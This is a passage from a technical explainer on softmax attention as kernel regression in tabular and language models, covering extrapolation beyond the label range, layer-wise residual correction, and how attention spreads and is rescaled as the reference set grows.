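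They applied both measures to the regression versions of five models, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, on four datasets with 256 reference rows. Every model failed the fixed-weight test on every dataset. Interactions between labels accounted for 23% to 92% of the curvature left after the first correction, averaging 63%. On the two datasets where they also tested untrained copies of the same networks, that share was at most 3.4% for the copies and at least 29% for the trained models, so the interaction comes mainly from training.

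Most of the interaction between labels passes through the attention scores. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the scores at their usual values but left their dependence on the labels out of the derivatives, the interaction fell by 85% on average. If attention is treated as a kernel, the labels therefore help determine that kernel. In a separate test on four of the models, they replaced the scores with those the network computes when all labels are zero. The error grew in 13 of 16 cases, and the median ratio of new to old error was about five. Some of that increase may come from combining scores from one run with internal vectors from another.

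A fixed-weight rule still only roughly approximates these models. Nguyen and colleagues drew many plausible sets of labels for the same rows, recorded the models' predictions, and fitted one set of weights per query. On new draws, these weights explained a median of 72% of the variation in the predictions. With shuffled labels, which destroy the relation between rows and labels, the median was 48%. The same procedure recovered a Nadaraya–Watson estimator perfectly, so the unexplained variation reflects a real difference between these models and classical kernel regression.

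Letting labels influence the attention scores may help when some labels are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on random smooth functions in which 15% of the labels were outliers. A model that could use the labels only linearly had 96% more squared error than a standard transformer. A model that computed its attention scores from the inputs alone, but processed the labels through a separate non-linear path, had 9% more. Using the labels non-linearly therefore helped in this test, but letting them change the attention scores was not essential. The tests on the large models cannot show whether their predictions benefit in the same way.

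All of this concerns regression, so it does not test TabPFN-3's classification decoder. But the same issue arises there, because the labels enter the network before it computes the keys. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about KernelICL, whose kernel is explicit but whose vectors already depend on the labels. When a row has 40% of the weight in such a model, 40% of that prediction comes from the row's label. Correcting an error in that label might not shift the prediction by 40 points, however, because the correction could also change the weights.

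### What happens before the lookup

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) studied what TabPFN v2 computes on the way to its answer. They gave it tables that followed simple formulas such as $z = a \cdot b + c$, then trained linear probes to read quantities from its internal vectors. The probes recovered the product $a \cdot b$ from the middle layers, but the signal faded in later layers. They recovered the final answer from layer 5 onwards, although applying the model's own output map to the intermediate vectors gave the right answer only from about layer 7 or 8.

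These results suggest that the network computes intermediate quantities as well as comparing rows. They are weaker evidence than an intervention would give, because a probe can find information the model never uses. The product is also correlated with the answer, so a probe could partly recover it from a vector that held only the answer.

The same paper tried to read the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the rule $z = \alpha x + \beta y$ from TabPFN v2's vectors. A probe trained on vectors from many separate tables failed, but a probe succeeded when all the rules were in one large table with a column that indicated which rule applied. TabPFN v2 apparently does not store coefficients in the same form across tables, and the successful probe may have learned to recognise the rules instead of decoding their coefficients.

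The function vectors of language models work on prompts other than the ones they came from. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with the regression version of TabPFN-2.5. They computed a direction from one set of rows and added it to the model's internal vectors for other rows, but the error hardly improved. They attribute this to the model representing the task only in the attention between the rows of a particular table, though they tested just one task.

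## Predicting beyond the labels in the reference set

A flat larger than any on the estate agent's list should probably cost more than any flat on the list. An attention head that returns an average of the listed prices cannot predict a price above the highest one listed, however well it measures similarity.

### Why an average stays inside the label range

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so a head that reads out labels returns a *convex combination* of them, meaning a weighted average without negative weights. Let $y_{\max}$ be the largest label in the reference set. Because the weights add up to one,

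$$y_{\max} - \hat{y} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(y_{\max} - y_i).$$

No term on the right is negative, so the prediction $\hat{y}$ cannot exceed $y_{\max}$. The same argument with the smallest label gives the lower limit. The proof doesn't depend on the scores, so training the similarity function cannot move predictions outside these limits. If the values are vectors, the output lies in their *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains them all, which is a triangle for three vectors.

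The earlier example had inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 4, the squares of the inputs. For a query of 5, the true answer is 25. The Gaussian kernel with $\beta = 1$ puts 97% of the weight on key 2 and predicts 3.91. A sharper lookup moves the prediction toward 4 but never above it, and a flatter one moves it toward 1.67, the average of the labels.

A straight line fitted to the same three points by least squares is $\hat{y} = 2x - 1/3$, which gives 9.67 for the query. This is well outside the label range but less than half of 25, so leaving the range is necessary for a good prediction here but not sufficient. A parabola through the three points does give 25, but the curve $x^2 + x(x-1)(x-2)$ also passes through them and gives 85. The reference set provides no basis for choosing between the two. This far from the data, any prediction depends on an assumption about the shape of the function,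 which has to come from another source, such as the tasks on which the model trained.

### Classes without examples

In classification, the lookup gives each class its share of the total weight, so a class with no items in the reference set gets a probability of zero. The probabilities of the other classes still add up to one, so the lookup can give a wrong class a high probability. With keys 0, 1 and 2 labelled red, blue and blue, the Gaussian kernel gives the query 5 a 99.97% chance of being blue, even if its true label is green.

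TabPFN-3's classification decoder has the same form, so a class with no row in the table gets only the tiny minimum value that keeps the logarithms finite. One remedy is to mix the lookup with a second source of predictions. The nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal and colleagues mixes it with the predictions of a standard language model, which gives every word in its vocabulary some probability, so the combined model can still predict words missing from the stored passages.

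### One head and a whole transformer

The limit applies to a single head's average of its values. If the value and output matrices double every label, the head's range also doubles. In *Settling*, Saad Saoud (2026) proves only this limit for attention and warns against extending it to complete transformers, because non-linear layers can move an average outside the hull. For example, a feed-forward layer that receives 3.91 could in principle return 25.

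Saad Saoud mainly considers averages that are inside the range but wrong. If two paths around an obstacle are equally good, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which runs into the obstacle. In 100 simulated layouts, the averaging method always hit an obstacle, while a procedure that started near the average and corrected it step by step avoided them in 99. The procedure had the obstacles' positions, so this tested the idea on a problem with a known answer. Similarly, if a query's neighbours have labels of 0 and 4 and its own label must be one or the other, the average of 2 is within the range but certainly wrong.

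### Two heads with opposite signs

A layer with two softmax heads can predict values outside the range of the labels in its reference set, and training produces weights that do this. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single attention layer from random initial weights on prompts that each contained 40 noisy examples of a new linear function of five inputs. After training, each head could be described by a multiplier $\omega$ on the dot products between query and keys and a multiplier $\mu$ on the head's output. Within each head, the two multipliers always had the same sign.

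A layer with one head learned $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$, which is ordinary kernel regression with its output scaled up by 42%. A layer with two heads learned $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.50$ in one head, and the same numbers with minus signs in the other. The negative head gives the most weight to the examples that point away from the query and subtracts their labels. This helps with a linear function because a low label on the opposite side of the origin is evidence for a high label at the query.

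Write $\gamma$ for the size of $\omega$ and $s_i = x_i \cdot x_q$ for the dot product of example $i$ with the query. The two heads together predict

$$\hat{y} = \mu\left(\frac{\sum_i e^{\gamma s_i}\,y_i}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_j}} - \frac{\sum_i e^{-\gamma s_i}\,y_i}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma s_j}}\right).$$

When $\gamma s_i$ is small, $e^{\gamma s_i}$ is close to $1 + \gamma s_i$. With $n$ examples whose mean dot product is $\bar{s}$, the positive head's weight on example $i$ is then about $\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \gamma(s_i - \bar{s})\right)$, and the negative head's weight is about $\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \gamma(s_i - \bar{s})\right)$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the constant part and leaves

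$$\hat{y} \approx 2\mu\gamma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})\right)\cdot x_q,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. The expression in large brackets is the covariance of the inputs with the labels, which has one entry for each input. The prediction is therefore linear in the query, although each head computes an average.

The formula is also equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared error of a linear regression with centred inputs, starting from zero coefficients with a step size of $2\mu\gamma$. He and colleagues derive the best step size from the noise and the number of examples. In their setting it is 0.879, and the trained heads' step size was 0.887.

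In the running example, the covariance is 4/3. A step size of 1.5 gives a slope of 2, the same as the least-squares line, and a prediction of 10 for the query 5. The exact two-head formula follows this line only up to a point, because each head's average stays inside the label range. The difference between the averages cannot be larger than the width of that range, here 4, so the output cannot be larger than $4\mu$. The table shows two pairs of heads with the same step size:

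| Query | Linear approximation | Heads with $\gamma = 0.1$, $\mu = 7.5$ | Heads with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\mu = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.60 | 5.47 |
| 20 | 40 | 25.5 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 30.0 | 6.00 |

A smaller $\gamma$ with a larger $\mu$ keeps the slope the same and raises the ceiling. He et al. prove that a close approximation of the training loss approaches its lowest value as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero. But the loss is nearly flat in that direction, so the $\gamma$ that training reaches depends on details such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Two models could therefore predict equally well on ordinary queries, yet their predictions could level off at very different distances.

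For the trained two-head layer, a typical dot product is about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ in size, so typical scores are about 0.3 and the linear approximation is good. For a query ten times as long, the scores would be about 3 and the layer's output would start to level off. This prediction follows from the formula, but the experiments do not show it directly because their queries came from the same distribution as the examples.

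Adding heads beyond two does not change the predictor. In a layer with four heads, one was positive, two shared the negative role and the last had numbers close to zero. All the layers with two or more heads had nearly the same error, which was lower than with one head. For large problems with the same noise and the same ratio of inputs to examples, a theorem shows that the error of the gradient step is at most about 2.1 times that of the best possible predictor. He et al. also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, including $1 + \tanh(x)$, and the heads again split into opposite signs. The linear prediction therefore depends on normalising and subtracting, and does not require the exponential.

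The training functions all passed through the origin, and so does the learned predictor. For a query of zero, both heads weight every example equally, so their averages cancel and the prediction is zero whatever the labels are. To predict prices in a market where even the smallest flat costs €100,000, the predictor would need something extra to supply the base price.

### Correcting errors layer by layer

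A deeper network can leave the label range with averages alone, because later layers need not average the original labels. Suppose that the first layer predicts the label of every item, including the reference items, whose labels are known. The *residual* of a reference item is its label minus its prediction. If the next layer averages the residuals and adds the result to the earlier prediction, it corrects part of the error. Each further layer does the same with what is left:

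$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\bigl(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the prediction for $x$ after $\ell$ layers, $f_0$ is zero and $r$ is a step size. A transformer can do this by keeping each item's remaining error in the position that first held its label.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, show that this procedure is closely related to gradient descent on the squared error over the reference set. Each step adjusts a whole function by adding kernels centred on the reference items, rather than adjusting a list of coefficients as ordinary gradient descent does. The equivalence is exact if attention uses the raw values of a Mercer kernel as its weights. Softmax attention also divides by the sum of the weights, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

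With softmax weights from the Gaussian kernel and a step size of 1, the running example develops as follows:

| Layers | Prediction for 2 (true value 4) | Prediction for 5 (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 5.21 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 5.99 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 7.52 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 8.98 |

After the first layer, the prediction for key 2 is 1.36 too low. Query 5 puts nearly all its weight on key 2, so the second layer raises its prediction by about 1.3, to above 4. In the limit of many layers, the stack is equivalent to a single softmax average with the labels 0, 1 and 4 replaced by 1.33, −4.29 and 9.39. Predictions are still confined to a convex hull, now that of the corrected values, so none can exceed 9.39 and this predictor also levels off.

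Without the softmax's division, the limit is kernel ridge regression with no penalty, which predicts 0.06 for the query 5 with the Gaussian kernel. Kernel ridge regression can predict values outside the label range, but this query is so far from the data that all its similarities are tiny, which brings the prediction close to zero. If the kernel is the plain product of two inputs, the same procedure converges to the least-squares line through the origin and predicts 9.00. The choice of kernel is therefore an assumption about what happens beyond the data.

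Cheng and colleagues study labels drawn from a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over random functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. They prove that if attention uses the same kernel, its prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers grows. In experiments on up to eight layers, attention with the matching kernel generally did best among the unnormalised versions. When trained on data from either a linear or an exponential kernel, a two-head layer with one head of each kind did as well on that data as the matching single head. A network with several kernels available can therefore learn which one to rely on.

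Softmax attention did best on functions from the exponential kernel when there were few layers and many examples. With six examples and five or more layers, unnormalised exponential attention was more accurate. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the softmax version progresses faster per layer but uses the examples less efficiently. All inputs were on the unit sphere, so none of these experiments had a query as far from its examples as 5 is from 0, 1 and 2.

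A transformer can carry out this procedure, but training may not produce it. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied linear attention trained on random regression problems in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They proved that the training loss has critical points, where its gradient is zero, at which each layer carries out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent. Preconditioning rescales the directions of the input so that a single step size suits them all. Cheng and colleagues extended this to non-linear attention, including softmax. In their experiments, training consistently reached the predicted settings. When they left the value matrices unconstrained, the layers also transformed the inputs between steps, so the similarity of two items changed from one layer to the next.

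It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that an influential paper in this line of work refers to transformers in general in its summary but studied small models, usually with one layer, trained on toy tasks. The objection also applies to the experiments here. They show how a stack of attention layers can extrapolate and that training on regression problems can produce such a stack, but training on ordinary text puts much less pressure on a model to develop one.

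### Attention layers without the limit

Researchers have also changed the attention layer itself so that a single head's output can lie outside the convex hull. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, objected to the softmax because it confines each head's output to the hull. Their example of a function that a head therefore cannot compute is exclusive or, which is 1 if its two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a head averages one value for each input. If both inputs are 0, the average is the value for 0, so that value must be 0. Likewise, the value for 1 must be 0, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 1. Every average of the two values is then 0, so the head cannot return 1 when the inputs differ. Several heads and layers together can represent the function.

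Their replacement subtracts the mean from the scores and divides them by their standard deviation, then applies a learned multiplier and a learned offset, which start at 1 and 0. The resulting weights can be negative and need not add up to one. In the running example with dot-product scores, the query 5 gives weights of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 and a prediction of 4.90, which is above the largest label. However, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the query's size, so every positive query gets 4.90 and the head cannot follow a trend.

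Richter and Wattenhofer trained more than 25,000 small models on artificial tasks. In one, the model had to point to the smallest, first or largest number in a sequence, depending on which numbers the sequence contained. Every design they tried learned this task with some settings, but the designs with softmax weights learned it over a narrower range. This supports their view that the softmax constraint makes training more fragile. The task has no labels to extrapolate, so the result is not evidence that removing the constraint improves predictions beyond the reference set.

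Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, kept the softmax and stretched its output. Their models predict one number from an input with many parts, such as the frames of a video, and use attention to combine the vectors of the parts. If $\mu$ is the plain average of the vectors $h_i$, the new layer returns

$$v = \mu + g\sum_i \alpha_i\,(h_i - \mu),$$

where a small network chooses the factor $g \ge 1$ for each input. A factor of 1 gives ordinary attention, and a larger one pushes the output further from the average in the same direction. Applied to the labels in the running example with $g = 2$, the formula turns 3.91 into 6.15. If a developer caps the factor at 2, which Yan and colleagues suggest as an option, no query could get more than 6.33.

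Yan and colleagues wanted to improve the correlation between predictions and true values, which often stops rising early in training even though the squared error keeps falling. When the parts of an input are very similar, their hull is small and attention can improve little on a plain average. They prove that attention can change the correlation by at most $2R/(S-R)$, where $R$ measures the size of the hulls and $S$ the spread between inputs. For one of their video datasets, they report a spread of 0.098 within clips and 0.170 between them. If we use these figures for $R$ and $S$, the bound is 2.7, which is too loose to rule anything out because a correlation can never change by more than 2.

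The full method also sharpens the attention when the parts are similar and strengthens the training signal for correlation. The table shows its effect on three tabular datasets, where the parts are the columns of a row. The changes in error are relative to the same transformer with ordinary attention:

| Dataset | Correlation, ordinary attention | Correlation, full method | Correlation, full method without stretching | Change in squared error, full method | Change in squared error, without stretching |
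|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.556 | 0.598 | 0.575 | −5.2% | −1.9% |
| Popularity of online news | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.410 | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| Superconductors | 0.920 | 0.930 | 0.920 | −10.7% | −4.3% |

Without the stretching, more than half of the gain in correlation disappears on every dataset, so leaving the hull accounts for much of the benefit. The gains in these tables are modest. On a pathology dataset with very similar neighbouring image regions, the mean correlation over all predicted genes rose from 0.629 to 0.716, although results varied widely across the three data splits. In all of these experiments, attention combines the parts of a single input and a learned linear layer then makes the prediction, so they don't test whether stretching helps when the values are the labels of other examples.

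Cubit, the transformer variant that Zheng and colleagues built on kernel ridge regression, can also predict outside the range of the stored labels. Its attention layer multiplies the values by the inverse of a matrix of similarities among the stored items, then takes an ordinary softmax average of the result. The average is still convex, but it is taken over corrected values, as in the residual example. If both steps use that example's softmax-normalised Gaussian weights and there is no ridge penalty, a single layer gives 8.98, the value that a long residual stack approaches. Inverting a matrix can produce very large numbers, so the layer also rescales the values by a learned factor that stays between fixed bounds.

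Cubit predicts text slightly but consistently better than a standard transformer. With 350 million parameters, its loss on a large collection of web text was 3.317, compared with 3.344 for the transformer. With 1.3 billion, the losses were 3.185 and 3.210. The larger Cubit model also averaged 51.8% on seven standard question-answering and reasoning tests, compared with 51.5% for the transformer, and scored higher on four of them. The values in these models are internal vectors, not labels, and none of the tests requires predicting a number larger than any in the input.

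## How the size of the reference set affects retrieval

In a softmax average, every item added to the reference set takes some of the weight from the others, so the weight on the best match depends on the size of the set. A lookup that works at the sizes used in training can therefore fail on a larger set, even if the similarity function still ranks every item correctly. The output stays within the range of the labels at any size.

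### The gap a match needs

Suppose the best match scores $\Delta$ higher than each of the other $n-1$ items, which all have the same score. As in the formula for matching labels in a prompt, the best match then counts $e^{\Delta}$ and each rival counts 1, which gives the best match a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Solving for the gap gives $\Delta = \log(n-1) + \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The gap needed for a given weight therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals, by about 0.69 each time that number doubles:

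| Items in the reference set | Weight on the best match at a gap of 4.9 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 0.35 | 7.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 16.0 |

If the rivals have different scores and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best match's score and the closest rival's, the formula gives a lower bound on the best match's weight.

### Bounded scores must spread

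A model could keep its best match ahead if the gap grew along with the reference set. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that an ordinary softmax cannot keep this up. Suppose every score lies between two fixed numbers $m$ and $M$, however many items there are, and the temperature $\theta$ is fixed and above zero. An item's exponentiated score is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and the sum over all items is at least $n\,e^{m/\theta}$. Dividing one by the other gives an upper limit on the item's weight, and exchanging $m$ and $M$ gives a lower one:

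$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-(M-m)/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{(M-m)/\theta}.$$

Both limits shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so every weight goes to zero as the set grows.

Attention scores in a transformer are bounded under fairly broad assumptions. If the inputs come from a finite vocabulary, their embeddings lie in a bounded region. Continuous feed-forward layers map that region to another bounded one, and softmax attention returns weighted averages of the values, which lie in their convex hull. The queries and keys of every layer, and their dot products, therefore stay within fixed limits. The same is true for a table of numbers if preprocessing keeps them within a fixed range.

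How soon the weights spread depends on $M-m$, the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this difference in the language model Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the attention heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. By the gap formula, a head with a difference of 5.7 can give a single token at most about 7% of the weight at that length. A head with a difference of 14.8 could give one token nearly all the weight, and this maximum falls below half only beyond about 2.6 million tokens.

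They also trained a network with a single attention head to find a maximum. Each item has a class and a priority between 0 and 1, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. Training used sets of at most 16 items. With ten classes, guessing is right 10% of the time:

| Items in the set | Accuracy | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
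| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The *adaptive temperature* in the last column lowers the temperature when the weights are very spread out, without retraining the network. It helped at every size from 64 up, but by less than four points. A sharper softmax can help only if the right item has the highest score, and Veličković and colleagues point out that on large sets the right item often does not.

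### When the top match is wrong

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) studied spreading and errors in the scores on separate tasks. The task for spreading was the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if every attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. A lookup has to find two cards on the table that complete a set with the card in hand, so the competing candidates are pairs of cards. Mohsenvand set the layer's weights by hand so that a completing pair always outscored the nearest miss by the same margin.

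With its sharpness tuned for tables of 8 cards, the layer began to make mistakes at 48 cards. When the sharpness grew with the logarithm of the number of pairs, as the gap formula requires, it made none at any size tested, up to 364 cards (about 66,000 pairs). Sharpening also worked on six layers that had learned the game on tables of 8 cards. At 364 cards they were right 72.0% of the time. Multiplying their scores by 8 raised this to 99.7%, and taking only the top match gave 99.8%.

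Results differed on the maximum task, for which Mohsenvand trained new networks of the same design. At 4,096 items, they were right on 17.6% of sets with the ordinary softmax and on 36.3% when only the top match counted. Almost two thirds of the answers were still wrong even when no weight was spread over the other items.

The cause was a small error in the learned scores. Within each class, the score rose with priority as it should, but each class also had its own constant offset, equal to between 0.0019 and 0.0060 of the priority range. In a set of 16 items, the two highest priorities are on average 0.059 apart, so the offsets rarely matter and training does little to remove them. In a set of 4,096, the average distance is 0.00024, and about a dozen items lie within 0.003 of the top. The offsets then determine which of these items scores highest. A simulation that used only the offsets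 predicted the accuracy of the 20 networks at 4,096 items to within 0.5 points on average.

These networks did worse than the published ones, by up to 18.5 points at some sizes, so the exact figure of 36.3% may not apply to the originals. The explanation is still consistent with the small gains from adaptive temperature.

Mohsenvand addresses this by comparing priorities directly inside the layer. For each item, the layer counts the rivals with a higher priority, then selects the item with none. In each of ten training runs, its accuracy stayed at 99.95% or higher, even with 16,384 items. A version with the same comparisons but soft counts instead of exact ones fell to 42% at 4,096 items, so the spreading and the scoring errors each needed a fix. The general form of this layer keeps a vector for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items, which would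 rule it out for a table of a million rows.

The maximum task is an unfavourable case for a similarity function with small errors. An item's class is unrelated to its priority, so two items with nearly equal scores are likely to have different labels. The theorem of Li and colleagues on nearest-neighbour prediction has the same weakness, because it requires a margin between the nearest item and the nearest one with a different label. In many real tables, rows that are nearly tied for the top match have the same label, so it does not matter which one ranks first.

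### When spreading does no harm

If every sale on the estate agent's list appeared twice, each copy would get half the original weight, and the predicted price of the 62-square-metre flat would still be €222,200 at a bandwidth of 10 square metres. A small weight on each item is a problem only if the answer depends on a few particular items.

In classification, the total weight on the matching items depends on their proportion. Suppose each matching item scores 2 higher than each of the others, and so gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight. If half the items match, they get 88% of the total weight in a set of any size. If only one item matches, it gets 33% of the weight among 16 items and 0.2% among 4,096. Adding rows from the same population therefore leaves the class shares roughly unchanged, while adding irrelevant rows reduces the weight on a rare match. In Qwen3-4B, the total weight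 on matching labels also held steady as prompts grew, contrary to the formula that Gao and Gao had fitted to shorter prompts.

For numerical labels that vary smoothly, spreading is part of how kernel regression works. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, analysed one query and $n$ random keys on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. With sharpness $\beta$, only keys within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ of the query get much weight. The sphere's surface has $d-1$ dimensions, so the number of keys that close is proportional to

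$$n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2}.$$

The number of keys with a substantial share of the weight stays constant as $n$ grows if $\beta$ grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. If $\beta$ grows faster, all the weight goes to the nearest key in the limit. If $\beta$ grows more slowly but still without limit, the weight of each key goes to zero, and the output becomes an average over a shrinking neighbourhood that contains more and more keys.

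When labels are noisy, kernel regression converges to the true average label only if the sharpness grows at this slower rate. If the sharpness stays fixed, more data still reduce the noise in the prediction, but the neighbourhood never shrinks, so the prediction converges to a smoothed version of the true function.

### Rescaling scores by the size of the input

Large models now counter unwanted spreading by making the sharpness depend on $n$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score $z_i$ by $s \log n$ before the softmax, where $s$ is a number that each head learns:

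$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{(s\log n)\,z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s\log n)\,z_j}}.$$

Since $e^{(s \log n) z}$ equals $n^{sz}$, a best match that leads equal rivals by $\Delta$ gets a weight of $1/(1+(n-1)\,n^{-s\Delta})$. As $n$ grows, this goes to one if $\Delta$ is larger than $1/s$ and to zero if it is smaller. With $s = 0.36$, for example, the threshold is about 2.8, and the rescaling leaves scores unchanged at 16 items and triples them at 4,096:

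| Gap before rescaling | Weight among 16 items | Among 4,096, ordinary softmax | Among 4,096, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.998 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

A head can therefore stay focused on clear matches in a large set and still average broadly when no item stands out.

The logarithm came from an experiment in which a language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each input length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve plus a constant. Nakanishi then trained the same model with the formula above, and its training loss was about 0.008 lower than with an ordinary softmax. In a test of recalling a seven-digit number attached to a city's name, it was reasonably accurate in texts about ten times as long as those in training, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. Part of that difference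 may come from the position encoding, because Nakanishi also changed one of its settings by a factor of 50 for the long texts, and this alone made the standard model worse at short lengths. Adding the formula to an already trained model gave only part of the benefit.

Tabular models use a more flexible version. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, rescale each component $q_i$ of a query vector separately:

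$$\tilde{q}_i = q_i \cdot g_i(\log n)\cdot\bigl(1+\tanh(h_i(q))\bigr).$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference rows, and $g$ and $h$ are small networks trained with the rest of the model. The factor $g_i$ adjusts the sharpness to the size of the table, and the last factor, which lies between 0 and 2, adjusts it to the query. Because every component has its own factor, the rescaling can also change how much each feature counts towards similarity, so a model may compare rows differently in a large table than in a small one.

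Qu and colleagues tested the idea on points in a plane. One class had a single reference row, and up to 15,000 other rows formed four clusters elsewhere. The model had to classify 20 new points close to the lone row. Without rescaling, accuracy fell sharply as the clusters grew. Nakanishi's version stayed accurate for longer but also degraded badly at the largest sizes, while the query-dependent version stayed at 100%. Spreading attention does the most harm in cases like this, where a rare match is surrounded by irrelevant rows.

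On 60 real datasets, adding the rescaling improved the model by about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons against the version without it. These tests used at most 2,048 reference rows, and training used up to about 920, so the result shows an improvement near the training size but is only weak evidence about very large tables. The finished TabICLv2 also did well on two datasets of roughly 600,000 rows, but its later pretraining included tables of up to 60,000 rows, which probably helped too.

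TabPFN-3 applies the same rescaling in every attention layer that compares rows, and in the decoder that averages the labels. Prior Labs adopted it to help the model generalise to large tables. The rescaling also makes the decoder slightly different from classical kernel regression. Duplicating every row of a 1,000-row table would leave an ordinary softmax average unchanged, but it raises $\log n$ by 10%, so the rescaled average puts slightly more weight on the most similar rows even though the table contains no new information.

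### How fast the sharpness should grow

Existing methods differ in how fast they increase the sharpness as the reference set grows. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved for a simplified model that it should grow like $\log n$. If it grows more slowly, all the tokens end up pointing in the same direction, and if it grows faster, they stop exchanging information. At the $\log n$ rate, going from 16 items to 4,096 would triple the sharpness. For random keys on a sphere in five dimensions, the rate found by Bruno and colleagues would multiply it by 16, because the closest competing keys get nearer to the query as the set grows. In 65 dimensions, the increase would be only 19%.

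Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting the items that score close to the best one. Let $N(t)$ be the number of items whose scores are within $t$ of the best, including the best itself. They prove that the critical sharpness is the maximum of $\log N(t)/t$ over $t > 0$. Well below it, the top items have nearly equal weights, and well above it, one item gets nearly all the weight. If all the other items trail the best by the same gap $\Delta$, the critical sharpness is $\log n/\Delta$, and the gap formula gives the best item half of the weight at that sharpness. Other arrangements of scores lead to other rates.

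Two experiments suggest that no single rate suits every model. Hayase and Karakida ran the language model Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, with a sharpness proportional to $(\log n)^{\xi}$. It predicted text best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5, although Qwen's own rule uses 1. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers in a model of 124 million parameters and found the best fit at $\xi$ between 0.4 and 0.5. This contradicts Nakanishi's result less than it seems to, because Nakanishi's curve had an added constant and theirs did not, and over a limited range of lengths $\sqrt{\log n}$ is hard to tell from a logarithm plus a constant.

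### When one item takes all the weight

Rescaling widens every gap, including those that come from an input's size rather than its relevance. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such gaps become too large. They trained small transformers on sequences of 11 to 40 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. In one task, the model had to decide whether every number was positive. The embedding multiplied each number by a fixed vector, so a large number became a long vector, and dot products favour long keys.

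When a sequence contained the value 70, nearly all the attention went to that value, and the model answered that every number was positive regardless of the others. The same models could classify each number in these sequences correctly on its own, so the information was available but was lost in the attention average. The failure also appeared in models without feed-forward layers, which suggests that attention caused it.

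A second task was to infer a linear function from examples. When the function was $f(x) = x$ and the inputs were 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42, the model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. The extreme input, 100, made the predictions for the other four inputs inaccurate.

Naim and colleagues put the threshold for this collapse at a gap of about 4. But under the gap formula, a gap of 4 gives the top item 78% of the weight among 16 items and 58% among 40, so a complete collapse at these lengths needs a larger gap. A value 70 standard deviations from the mean can easily produce a gap that large.

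Their alternative to the softmax replaces the exponential of a score $z$ with

$$(1+b\,|z|)^{\,p\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)},$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(z)$ is the sign of the score and training sets the numbers $b > 0$ and $p \ge 1$. The layer then divides by the sum, as usual. For positive scores, this function grows like a power of the score, which is much slower than an exponential. If the scores are 1, 1 and 2 and something multiplies all of them by a large factor, the softmax weight on the last item approaches 1. With $p = 2$, the new function's weight on it approaches only two thirds.

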